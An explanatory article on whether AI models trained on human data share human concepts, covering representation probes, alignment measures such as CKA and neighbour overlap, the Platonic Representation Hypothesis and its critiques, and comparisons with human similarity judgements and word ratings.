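# Whether AI systems trained on human data converge on human concepts of physics and mathematics

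## What it means for a machine to share a human concept

Artificial neural networks learn by adjusting many internal numbers until their outputs fit a set of examples, such as sentences, photographs or instrument readings. Engineers do not write concepts such as "planet" or "force" into them, but a trained network may still develop something that resembles the concepts people use. Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and philosophy disagree about how close the resemblance is and what produces it. In physics and mathematics, the question is whether a machine that predicts how objects fall or proves theorems uses the concepts of number, space, force and mass, or something else that works equally well.

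A language model (a network that learns to predict text), an image model (a network that learns from pictures) and a person might all treat the Moon as more similar to Mars than to a hammer. Their agreement alone would not show why. It may reflect the world, since the Moon and Mars are both round, rocky and in orbit around something larger. It may reflect common data, because people wrote the text, took the photographs and put the Moon and Mars in the same books. Or the models and the person may learn in a similar way, by grouping things that tend to appear together.

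### Looking inside a network

A network passes its input through layers of artificial neurons, simple units that each output one number. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that capable models converge on one shared statistical model of reality. It defines a representation as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^n$ that assigns each input in $\mathcal{X}$ a vector, which is a list of $n$ numbers. A vector is also a point in $n$-dimensional space, so one vector can be literally near another. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose vector for "dog" is close to "pet" and "furry" and far from "molasses".

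Nobody can read such a vector off a person, so cognitive scientists ask people how similar pairs of things are and then draw a map on which similar things lie close together. This technique is called multidimensional scaling. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews it among the ways of comparing people, brains and machines.

Because a vector's contents are unlabeled, researchers use a few tools to find out what information it holds. All of them can be illustrated with one imaginary network that receives the first few positions of a thrown ball and predicts where the ball will land.

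A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from another model's internal activity. For the ball network, a researcher records the activity vectors for a thousand throws with known launch speeds, then looks for a weighted sum of the vector's entries that gives the speed. In *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the network $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, its activity at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$, and the probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to the property $\hat{z}$. If $g$ gives the right speed for throws it was not trained on, the activity carries information about speed.

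A probe that recovers a ball's speed from a network is limited evidence that the network has a concept of speed, because the ball's early positions already determine its speed. A good enough probe could recover it even from a network that merely passed its input along. Belinkov describes two kinds of check. One runs the same probe on a network with random weights, from which probes can still extract a good deal of information. The other trains the probe on scrambled labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtracts that score from the real one.

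A probe can pass both checks even if the network doesn't use the speed to make its prediction. An intervention tests whether it does by changing the internal activity and checking how the output changes. The researcher shifts the vector in the direction that the probe associates with higher speed, enough to represent a throw at 12 metres per second instead of 10, and lets the network finish its calculation. Without air resistance, and on level ground, the distance grows with the square of the speed, so the predicted landing point should move 44 per cent further out. If it doesn't move, the network got its answer some other way.

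Symbolic regression is an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Given a projectile's launch speeds $v$, angles $\theta$ and distances $R$, the search tries combinations of sums, products, powers and sines, and keeps the short ones that fit well. It might return $R = v^2 \sin(2\theta)/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Researchers can run the same search on a network's internal activity to turn a vector into a formula a physicist can read. But the person who sets up the search chooses which operations and functions it can use, so a result in familiar symbols is partly due to that choice.

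Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. If every training throw is slower than 15 metres per second, the square law fits them all, but so does a curve that follows the square law up to that speed and then stays flat. Which one the learner chooses depends on its design or training. Huh and colleagues propose that deep networks are biased towards simple fits, and suspect that this bias grows stronger as networks get larger.

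### Putting a number on agreement

Researchers can rarely compare two networks' vectors directly, because the seventh neuron in one has no special connection with the seventh in the other, and the vectors may differ in length. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid this problem by measuring the similarity between every pair of items within each network, then comparing the two tables of similarities. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems relate the same items to each other in the same way.

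Neighbour overlap, or mutual k-nearest neighbours, is the measure that Huh and colleagues favour. For each item $i$, list its $k$ closest items in system A and in system B, take the share that the lists have in common, and average over all $N$ items:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|S_A(i) \cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

The table gives an example of this with six items and $k = 2$. The positions are invented, and each representation has only one dimension, so the distance between two items is the difference between their positions. The text model groups items by topic, while the image model groups them more by appearance and places Mars, which is round and reddish, next to an orange.

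| Item | Position, text model | Position, image model | Two nearest, text | Two nearest, image | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0 | 4 | Mars, Sun | Mars, orange | 1 |
| Mars | 1 | 6 | Moon, Sun | orange, Moon | 1 |
| Sun | 3 | 0 | Mars, Moon | Moon, Mars | 2 |
| Orange | 7 | 7 | Sun, hammer | Mars, Moon | 0 |
| Hammer | 12 | 12 | nail, orange | nail, orange | 2 |
| Nail | 13 | 13 | hammer, orange | hammer, orange | 2 |

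The lists share 8 of 12 places, an overlap of 0.67. Chance alone would give 0.40, because each item has only five possible neighbours. With ten neighbours among a thousand items, chance would give about 0.01, so a raw score means little unless the reader knows how many items were compared.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities at once. Write the representations as matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per item, and subtract from each column its average. In the simplest version, which Kornblith and colleagues call linear CKA,

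$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F \, \|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centred similarity tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a whole representation, or enlarging it evenly, leaves CKA unchanged, which is sensible because neither operation alters how the items stand to one another. With one number per item the formula shrinks to a squared correlation, and the six items give $116^2/(156 \times 120) = 0.72$.

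The two scores can diverge. Moving the hammer and the nail to 100 and 101 in both models raises CKA above 0.99, because the large distance between the tools and everything else outweighs the disagreements about the Sun and the orange. Neighbour overlap rises only to 0.75. Huh and colleagues chose a score based on neighbours partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. In physics it sometimes does matter, because a scale of masses has to get the long distances right as well as the short ones.

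### Three strengths of sharing

"Sharing a concept" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest sense of sharing a concept is making the same predictions. A network that applies the square law and one that looks up the most similar throw in its memory will agree on most ordinary throws. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that similar outputs can come from quite different representations, and that high agreement may only mean that the test inputs were easy. Networks that differ in this way tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

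In a more demanding sense, two systems share a concept if they relate items in the same way, which neighbour overlap and CKA measure. This still does not show which quantity a system has. If every throw uses the same ball, momentum (mass times velocity) is proportional to velocity, so a network that stores momentum and one that stores velocity will produce the same similarities up to an overall scale. Alignment scores cannot distinguish the two networks unless the throws include a ball of a different mass.

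Drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a general form of this difficulty for Huh and colleagues in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A state inside an animal or a machine might switch on when a dog is present and also, in bad light, when a horse is. Correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dogs or badly lit horses" and is always right. The question would remain even if two systems both had the state, with identical relations to all their other states. Landau and Keren propose that what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it.

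The strongest sense of sharing a concept requires the system to use the same quantity to reason about new cases. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish states that carry information, states that carry useful information in a format the system could exploit, and states that the system actually uses. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before that identity is easy to read out. Even easily readable information may still play no part in behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar criterion, proposed by Harding in 2023, under which a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform a given task, but objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general.

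The objection has some force for physical concepts. Mass matters because one quantity governs how hard a cart is to push, what a scale shows and how strongly a planet pulls on its moon. A system that used a separate quantity for each task would lack the concept, even if it used each one well. So the strongest claim needs an intervention showing that the system's answers depend on the quantity, and then tests showing that the system uses the same quantity in the same way on new kinds of problem.

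Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks with similar representations can still give different outputs. A high alignment score therefore does not guarantee matching outputs, even though that is supposedly a weaker kind of sharing, so each kind needs its own test.

### Where agreement could come from

The cases of the Moon and Mars suggest three explanations for agreement. It may come from the world, because reality has a structure that any good enough learner will find. It may come from the data, because human choices in the training material have passed human concepts on to the machine. Or it may come from the learner, because the systems are similar in design and training and would divide almost any material in similar ways. Muttenthaler and colleagues list experience, tasks and architecture among the things that shape a representation, in both brains and machines. In the eighteenth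 century, Immanuel Kant proposed a much stronger form of the explanation from the learner, arguing that the mind supplies the spatial and mathematical form in which nature appears to it.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge pressures of the second and third kinds. Researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, and the available computer hardware favours some designs over others. If people and networks both favour short, smooth rules, that shared preference may also lead them to the same rule, whether or not nature is simple.

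Quanta Magazine describes a way to rank the evidence by how much the models' training data differ. Models that learn from the same dataset may agree because they have picked up the same quirks in it. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned about the world, and agreement across different types of data, such as text and images, is better still. But people write captions and point cameras, so human choices shape both types of data. A sharper test would compare models whose training data contain different amounts of human input.

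| What the system learns from | What people supplied | Explanations that a match with human concepts leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Words, notation, choice of topics | World, data, learner |
| Raw measurements | Instruments, choice of what to record | World, learner, and data only through the choice of measurements |
| Rules alone, as when a program learns chess by playing itself | The rules | Learner, and whatever follows from the rules |

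Comparing the rows can help identify where a shared concept comes from. If a concept appears in systems that learn from text but never in systems that learn from measurements, human text is the likely source, provided the measurements were rich enough to reveal the concept. If it appears in both, inherited vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation. The last row matters most in mathematics because the consequences of a set of axioms do not depend on who derives them, although people still wrote the axioms. None of the rows rules out the learning system itself as the source of the concept. To test that, researchers have to keep the training material fixed and change the learning system, ideally to one that is not a neural network.

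Physics and mathematics are the hardest test of these explanations. Many people take their concepts to be universal: seven is prime in any notation, and a stone falls the same way whoever drops it. If the world forces any concepts on every learner, these should be among them. But people invented the notation, built the instruments and picked the problems, and training data reflects those choices. A network given positions in metres and times in seconds, for example, inherits a human decision about what is worth recording. Physicists also don't need a single set of concepts. They can compute a planet's orbit from forces, as Isaac Newton did, or from energies, using a method that Joseph-Louis Lagrange developed in the eighteenth century and that doesn't require the concept of force. Both methods give the same orbit, so a machine could predict it perfectly by a third method and share neither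 set of concepts.

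## Whether image models and language models arrive at the same representation

The best-known evidence that different networks develop the same concepts comes from photographs and captions, not from physics. In 2024, Huh and colleagues found that language models trained only on text and image models, some of them trained without any text, place some of the same things close together in their representations. They attributed this to the world that pictures and sentences have in common. They called the idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same objects.

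### The experiment with captioned images

Huh and colleagues first compared image models with each other. They passed 1,000 photographs of places through 78 networks and computed the neighbour overlap between the networks, using ten neighbours per photograph. They also tested each network on 19 classification tasks. Networks that did well on many of the tasks had similar representations, while the weak networks' representations varied more. However, 49 of the 78 networks shared one small design and differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. Part of the contrast may therefore come from whether the networks learned from real photographs.

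To compare an image model with a language model, researchers need items that both can process. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave each image to the image model and its caption to the language model. Each item's score is the fraction of its ten nearest neighbours that the two models share. A picture of a lighthouse scores 0.2 if two of the ten images nearest to it have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the image models had learned to name the contents of labelled pictures, some to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture, and some, called CLIP, to match pictures with captions. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so Huh and colleagues compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score.

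Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models also overlapped more with language models. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, which is far above the chance level of about 0.01 but still means that, on average, fewer than two of an image's ten neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

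The amount of human description also affected the score. CLIP models, which learn from captions, overlapped more with language models than other image models did, and further training on labelled pictures reduced this overlap. In a separate test, Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten detailed descriptions of images, and the shorter captions gave lower scores. They attribute this to lost information, since a caption that mentions only a lighthouse leaves out the sea and the weather. That explanation is plausible, but it means the score partly measures how fully people have described a picture.

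### Why the models might converge

Huh and colleagues name three pressures towards a shared representation. The first is the number of tasks, because each added task rules out some representations. For example, a network that only has to distinguish balls from bats can ignore speed, but it needs to represent speed if it must also predict where a ball lands. The second is size, because a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists. The third is the bias towards simple fits, which should lead large networks to the same solution.

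These pressures explain why networks trained on similar tasks converge. They don't by themselves ensure that the shared representation reflects reality, because people choose the tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one narrow purpose may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality.

They also offer a mathematical argument about what the models converge on. It assumes a simplified world made of separate events. Each event produces exactly one observation in each medium, such as one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same one. The learner is contrastive, which means that it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The best way to do this is to give each pair a similarity equal, up to a constant, to its pointwise mutual information:

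$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their separate probabilities. Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1 per cent of all five-minute periods, and occur together in 0.5 per cent. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01 per cent. The ratio is 50, so the PMI is about 3.9. Because every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, counting the pictures gives the same probabilities as counting the sentences. Two ideal learners, one trained on pictures and one on sentences, would therefore arrive at the same table of similarities, which would also describe the events themselves.

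The assumption that each event has its own observation does not hold for real data. The caption "a bridge" fits thousands of photographs, and no photograph corresponds to the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. People also write more about unusual events than ordinary ones, so the frequencies in text differ from those in the world. The language models in the experiment also learned by predicting words rather than contrasting pairs, although Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive training picks up co-occurrence too.

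Colour gives the argument some support. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and computed the PMI of each pair. The resulting colour map roughly matched one they derived from language models' representations of colour words. Both maps also resembled a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The pixel counts involve no captions, so shared wording is a less plausible explanation for this match than for the Wikipedia result. However, people still took the photographs, and colour is a favourable case because most colour words correspond to something a camera records.

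### How size inflates a score

Larger networks have more opportunities to resemble each other by accident. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity could therefore rise with capability even if the networks were not converging, because more capable models also tend to be larger. They identified a network's width (how many numbers each layer outputs) and depth (how many layers it has) as two sources of accidental similarity.

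Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance because CKA adds up the squared correlations between every column of one representation and every column of the other. Over a limited number of items, even unrelated columns have small accidental correlations, and their squares are positive, so they add up instead of canceling. Two networks with $d$ columns each have $d^2$ such pairs. If both networks output independent noise for $n$ items, the numerator of CKA averages about $nd^2$, and each of the two norms multiplied in the denominator is about $\sqrt{nd(n+d)}$. The chance score is therefore about $d/(n+d)$. When $d$ is much smaller than $n$, this is close to $d/n$, the rate that Gröger and colleagues give.

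The neighbour overlap expected by chance does not depend on network width. Each item has $n-1$ possible neighbours. If $k$ of them are picked independently at random for each network, the two sets share $k^2/(n-1)$ neighbours on average, and dividing by $k$ gives the chance score, $k/(n-1)$. The table applies both formulas to two networks of pure noise, with the 1,024 items and ten neighbours used in the Wikipedia experiment.

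| Width of both networks | Chance neighbour overlap | Chance CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0098 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.0098 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.0098 | 0.80 |

Real representations inflate CKA less than this, because their columns are correlated and behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but the inflation can still be large. Gröger and colleagues also prove that if two networks share a weak but genuine signal, widening them while keeping the number of items fixed pushes the measured CKA towards 1, whatever the true agreement.

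Depth matters because deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, while networks with 24 and 32 layers offer 768. The highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues show that the excess grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs, so going from 144 to 768 raises that limit by only about 16 per cent. This small effect adds to the effect of width, since deep networks are usually wide as well.

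### The shuffling correction

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how well the same two networks score when any real connection between their items is gone. This null calibration works as follows:

1. Compute the score between the two networks with every image matched to its own caption. If the study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, use that.
2. Shuffle the captions at random, so that the lighthouse may now go with the caption of a bridge. Apply the same shuffle to every layer and compute the highest score again.
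3. Repeat this, for example 200 times, to see what scores chance produces.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold $\tau$. At most about 5 per cent of unrelated pairs of networks would score above it.
5. Set any score at or below the threshold to zero, and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

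In an example with invented numbers, a CKA of 0.60 falls to a calibrated score of 0.20 when the threshold is 0.50. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 falls only to 0.14 when the threshold is 0.02.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Wikipedia experiment with 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one representation can be rotated onto the other, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The pattern was similar when they compared language models with models that process video, as long as the video models were large enough.

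The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models increasingly agree about which items are near each other, but not about how far apart they are. After calibration, a version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no agreement, even among close neighbours. The hypothesis is a weaker form of the Platonic one, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on all neighbours. It is named after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*.

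The correction weakens the conclusion people might draw from the original experiment more than it weakens the experiment itself. Huh and colleagues based their case on neighbour overlap, which holds up after the correction, and reported only a very weak trend with CKA. But their hypothesis describes a single shared model of reality, and their idealised learners agree on all the similarities between items, not just on which items are closest to each other.

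### Whether the correction removes too much

A threshold can also hide real agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that this may have happened with CKA. They use an exact formula for its chance score at a given pair of layers, $\sqrt{p_A p_B}/(n-1)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the effective numbers of independent dimensions in the two layers. Some layers have many more effective dimensions than others, so their chance scores are higher. When researchers take the highest score over all layers in every shuffle, these layers set the threshold, even if the real agreement lies in other layers.

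Suppose a pair of small networks has a raw CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, which gives a calibrated score of 0.29. A pair of larger networks has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, which gives 0.20. The raw score rises with size, and the calibrated score falls only because the threshold rises faster. Shi and colleagues measured this effect in four families of language models. The figures below are rank correlations between a model's size and its CKA with the image models. A correlation of 1 means the score always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

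| Language models | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That conclusion seems right, but it is not evidence that global convergence occurs. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes in the comparison, and three scores line up in order of size by chance one time in six.

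Another of their results concerns how Huh and colleagues cleaned the data. A few entries in a language model's vectors can be large enough to dominate every distance, so Huh and colleagues had good reason to cut off the highest values before computing distances. Without this step, the trend for BLOOMZ at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. This is awkward for both sides, because even the trend that survived the shuffling correction depends, in at least one model family, on how the data are cleaned.

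### Neighbours, trees and distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. The measure is the number of links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A model's minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

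For example, the text model's tree links the six items from the previous section in the order Moon, Mars, Sun, orange, hammer, nail. The image model's tree links them in the order Sun, Moon, Mars, orange, hammer, nail. Three of the five links (Moon–Mars, orange–hammer and hammer–nail) appear in both trees, so the overlap is 0.6.

You et al. found that tree overlap exceeded chance in all 204 pairs of models and generally grew with capability, as neighbour overlap did. They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models, measuring length relative to each model's own scale. When a 10 per cent difference in length removed about 60 per cent of a link's credit, the average neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the average tree score to 35 per cent. Under stricter settings, the trend with capability also flattened. They conclude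 that models share both local and global relations, but not distances.

Shi and colleagues dispute the evidence for shared global structure. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Of the three shared links in the example, Moon–Mars and hammer–nail are nearest-neighbour links, and only orange–hammer joins two groups. In the real models, about 88 per cent of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models. The evidence for shared global structure is therefore weaker than the tree scores suggest, and most of it repeats what the neighbour lists already showed.

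The measured agreement between models also depends on how many items are compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour search in much larger collections, including one of a million Wikipedia images. With more candidates, the image model and the language model each found a better match for an item, but they often stopped agreeing on which one. Shi and colleagues saw the same decline in another set of photographs. With ten neighbours, the typical overlap fell from 0.091 among 256 images to 0.0085 among 16,384. They attribute this at least partly to ten neighbours being a smaller share of a larger collection. Ten out of 256 make up a broad group, perhaps all the pictures of boats, whereas ten out of 16,384 might be pictures of one kind of boat from one angle. When they increased the number of neighbours along with the number of images, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

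The smaller overlap is about 14 times the chance level, compared with about twice the chance level among 256 images. The models therefore still share some structure at the finer scale, but a score of 0.0085 means that fewer than one in a hundred of their neighbours match. On present evidence, image and language models share mostly coarse structure.

Shi and colleagues attribute all these disagreements to researchers applying tests of different strength to the same models. They call this account the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on which distances are longer than others, and models that agree on that must have the same neighbour lists and the same trees. The reverse implications do not hold. Neighbour lists and trees do not determine each other either, so the tests form a branching order, or lattice, instead of a single scale. The Platonic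 hypothesis concerns the strongest kind of agreement, at the top of this order, but its main evidence comes from weaker tests near the bottom.

They also show that a learner's training goal can affect its representation even in ideal conditions. In a small artificial world like the one in the PMI argument, they trained contrastive learners with two standard training goals. Given enough examples, the learners almost always ranked all the distances among eight test items in the same order. The distances themselves still differed however much data the learners received, because each goal stretches the same relations differently. In the real image and language models, though, such stretching explained almost none of the mismatch, because the relations themselves differ as well as the scale.

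### Shared attributes

One possible reason why neighbours match better than distances is that models share a list of attributes but give them different importance. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe a model's vector for an item $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X) \odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has, and it is the same for every model. $M(X)$ gives each attribute a weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. $A$ assigns each attribute a direction in the model's vector space, and $\eta$ is noise. The weights, directions and noise differ between models.

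When comparing the Moon and Mars, a text model might give the most weight to both orbiting something, and an image model to both being round. As long as the weights do not differ too much and the noise is small, both models place the Moon nearer to Mars than to the hammer, though how much nearer may differ between the models. Bangachev and colleagues prove more generally that items sharing enough attributes end up close together in any model that meets the conditions.

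They tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions stand in for the attributes. As the theory predicts, the rewritten vectors often agreed better between image and language models than the originals. Subtracting each model's average vector also raised agreement, because the average reflects the model more than the item.

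Their theory also suggests that a wider network can keep the directions for different attributes closer to right angles, so that they interfere less with one another. Some of the rise in CKA with width could therefore reflect genuine similarity rather than the accidental similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe.

Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models (networks that turn passages into vectors for searching and sorting) represent common words more similarly than rare ones. The difference was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, the same way sampling error falls as a sample grows. If this holds for concepts in general, the models' representations will be most similar for the concepts people write about most. A concept that is fundamental in nature but rarely mentioned could remain imprecisely represented in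 every model.

### From everyday concepts to physics

For general concepts, the experiments support a modest version of convergence. Networks trained separately on images and on text agree well above chance on which things are similar, and by the usual measure this agreement tends to increase with capability. But none of the experiments intervened on a network to test whether it uses these similarities.

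The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Huh, Gröger, You, Shi and their colleagues all use the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and largely the same families of language models, which newer systems have long overtaken. Since people chose these pictures for an encyclopedia and wrote their captions, these experiments cannot show whether the models' agreement comes from the world or from the data.

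"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" does not test concepts of physics or mathematics. Huh and colleagues list mass, force and torque among the observations that their idealised argument could cover, but they tested models only on pictures and words. They also report that language models whose representations overlap more with an image model's solve more school mathematics problems. A more capable language model would be expected to have both a higher overlap and a higher mathematics score, so this does not show that the two kinds of model share a concept of number.

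Physical quantities would also need a stricter test than neighbour overlap. Suppose a model represents weights of 1, 2, 4 and 20 kilograms by the positions 1, 2, 4 and 7 on a line. Each weight has the same nearest neighbour as it would on a correct scale, so the overlap is perfect when only one neighbour per item is compared. But the heaviest weight appears seven times as heavy as the lightest instead of twenty times, and any calculation of force or momentum that used those positions would be wrong.

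## How model concepts compare with human judgements and brain activity

Two neural networks might agree because their designs are similar. That explanation is less likely when a model agrees with a person, because people learn with bodies and senses, and from far less text. Researchers have compared how people and models sort everyday objects and rate words, and have used models to predict recordings of brain activity. However, these comparisons cannot rule out that the agreement comes from the human data used to train the models.

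### The odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object affects how people compare the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together when the third object is a table but perhaps not when it is wine.

Researchers turn these choices into a map by giving each object $i$ a list of weights $x_i$, none of them negative, on dimensions such as "food" or "metal". The predicted probability that someone pairs $i$ with $j$ and leaves out $k$ is

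$$P(ij \mid k) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

where $x_i \cdot x_j$ multiplies the two objects' weights on each dimension and adds up the results. As an invented example, let the weights for food and drink be (1.5, 0) for the tomato, (1, 1) for milk, (0.5, 1.5) for wine and (0, 0) for the table. The tomato then goes with milk 69 per cent of the time when the third object is the table, but only 32 per cent of the time when it is wine. A computer adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the choices, while keeping as many weights as possible at zero.

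In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such choices from each of two models, both now several generations old. The triplets were drawn from 1,854 objects, and more than 12,000 people had already judged photographs of the same triplets. ChatGPT-3.5, which processes only text, received the objects' names and short definitions, while Gemini Pro Vision received the photographs.

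Du and colleagues described each model's choices, and people's, with a separate 66-dimensional map. The human map predicted 64 per cent of people's unseen choices. Chance would give 33 per cent, and the ceiling is about 67 per cent because people don't always agree on a triplet. ChatGPT-3.5's map predicted 57 per cent of its own choices (ceiling 65 per cent), and Gemini's predicted 63 per cent (ceiling 74 per cent). These figures show that each system's choices follow a pattern, but not that the systems choose alike.

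The three maps partly overlap. Du and colleagues count 38 of the 66 dimensions as common to all three, including animals, food and transport. However, they require a correlation of only 0.2, which means one dimension may account for as little as 4 per cent of the variation in another. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's match a human one. Only the human map has dimensions for red, white and black, while the models' maps have separate dimensions for narrow categories such as vegetables and headwear.

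Image models can differ from people in the opposite way. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied VGG-16, an older network that classifies photographs. Its similarities between objects correlated with people's at 0.55. But most human dimensions concerned what an object is or what it is for, whereas the network relied more on how it looks. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in content. The network's "animal" dimension was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals.

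Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time from each map to find which mattered most to each choice. People and the network often picked the same odd one out but relied on different dimensions to do so. Matching choices are therefore weak evidence of a shared concept, as are matching predictions from two networks that work out a ball's landing point by different methods.

The result also depends on whether researchers question a model or examine its vectors. When Du and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL, a model that processes text and images, to choose the odd one out, the similarities implied by its answers correlated with people's at 0.70. Similarities computed directly from its image vectors correlated at only 0.42. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports that human concepts had much the same structure whether people listed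 features, judged triplets or rated pairs, while the structure of a language model's concepts depended more on the task.

If networks were converging on a model of reality that people share, larger networks should match people better. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that size and architecture made almost no difference to how well image models matched human similarity judgements. The training images and goal mattered much more. Re-weighting a network's vectors to fit one set of human judgements also considerably improved its match to others. This suggests that the networks already contained much of the relevant information but weighted it differently from people, as in the account of shared attributes by Bangachev and colleagues.

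### What text leaves out

Ratings of single words can show which aspects of a concept a model recovers from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. Seven of the 18 scales covered qualities not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting, concrete or large a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body.

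The match was closest on the first group of scales and weakest on movement. Xu and colleagues checked whether each model's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings less than people's ratings agreed with each other. They found no evidence of such a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first group, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. The table gives the shortfall in standard deviations for the scales closest to physical concepts. A negative number means that the model's ratings agreed with people's ratings more than people's ratings agreed with each other.

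| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.30 | −0.61 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
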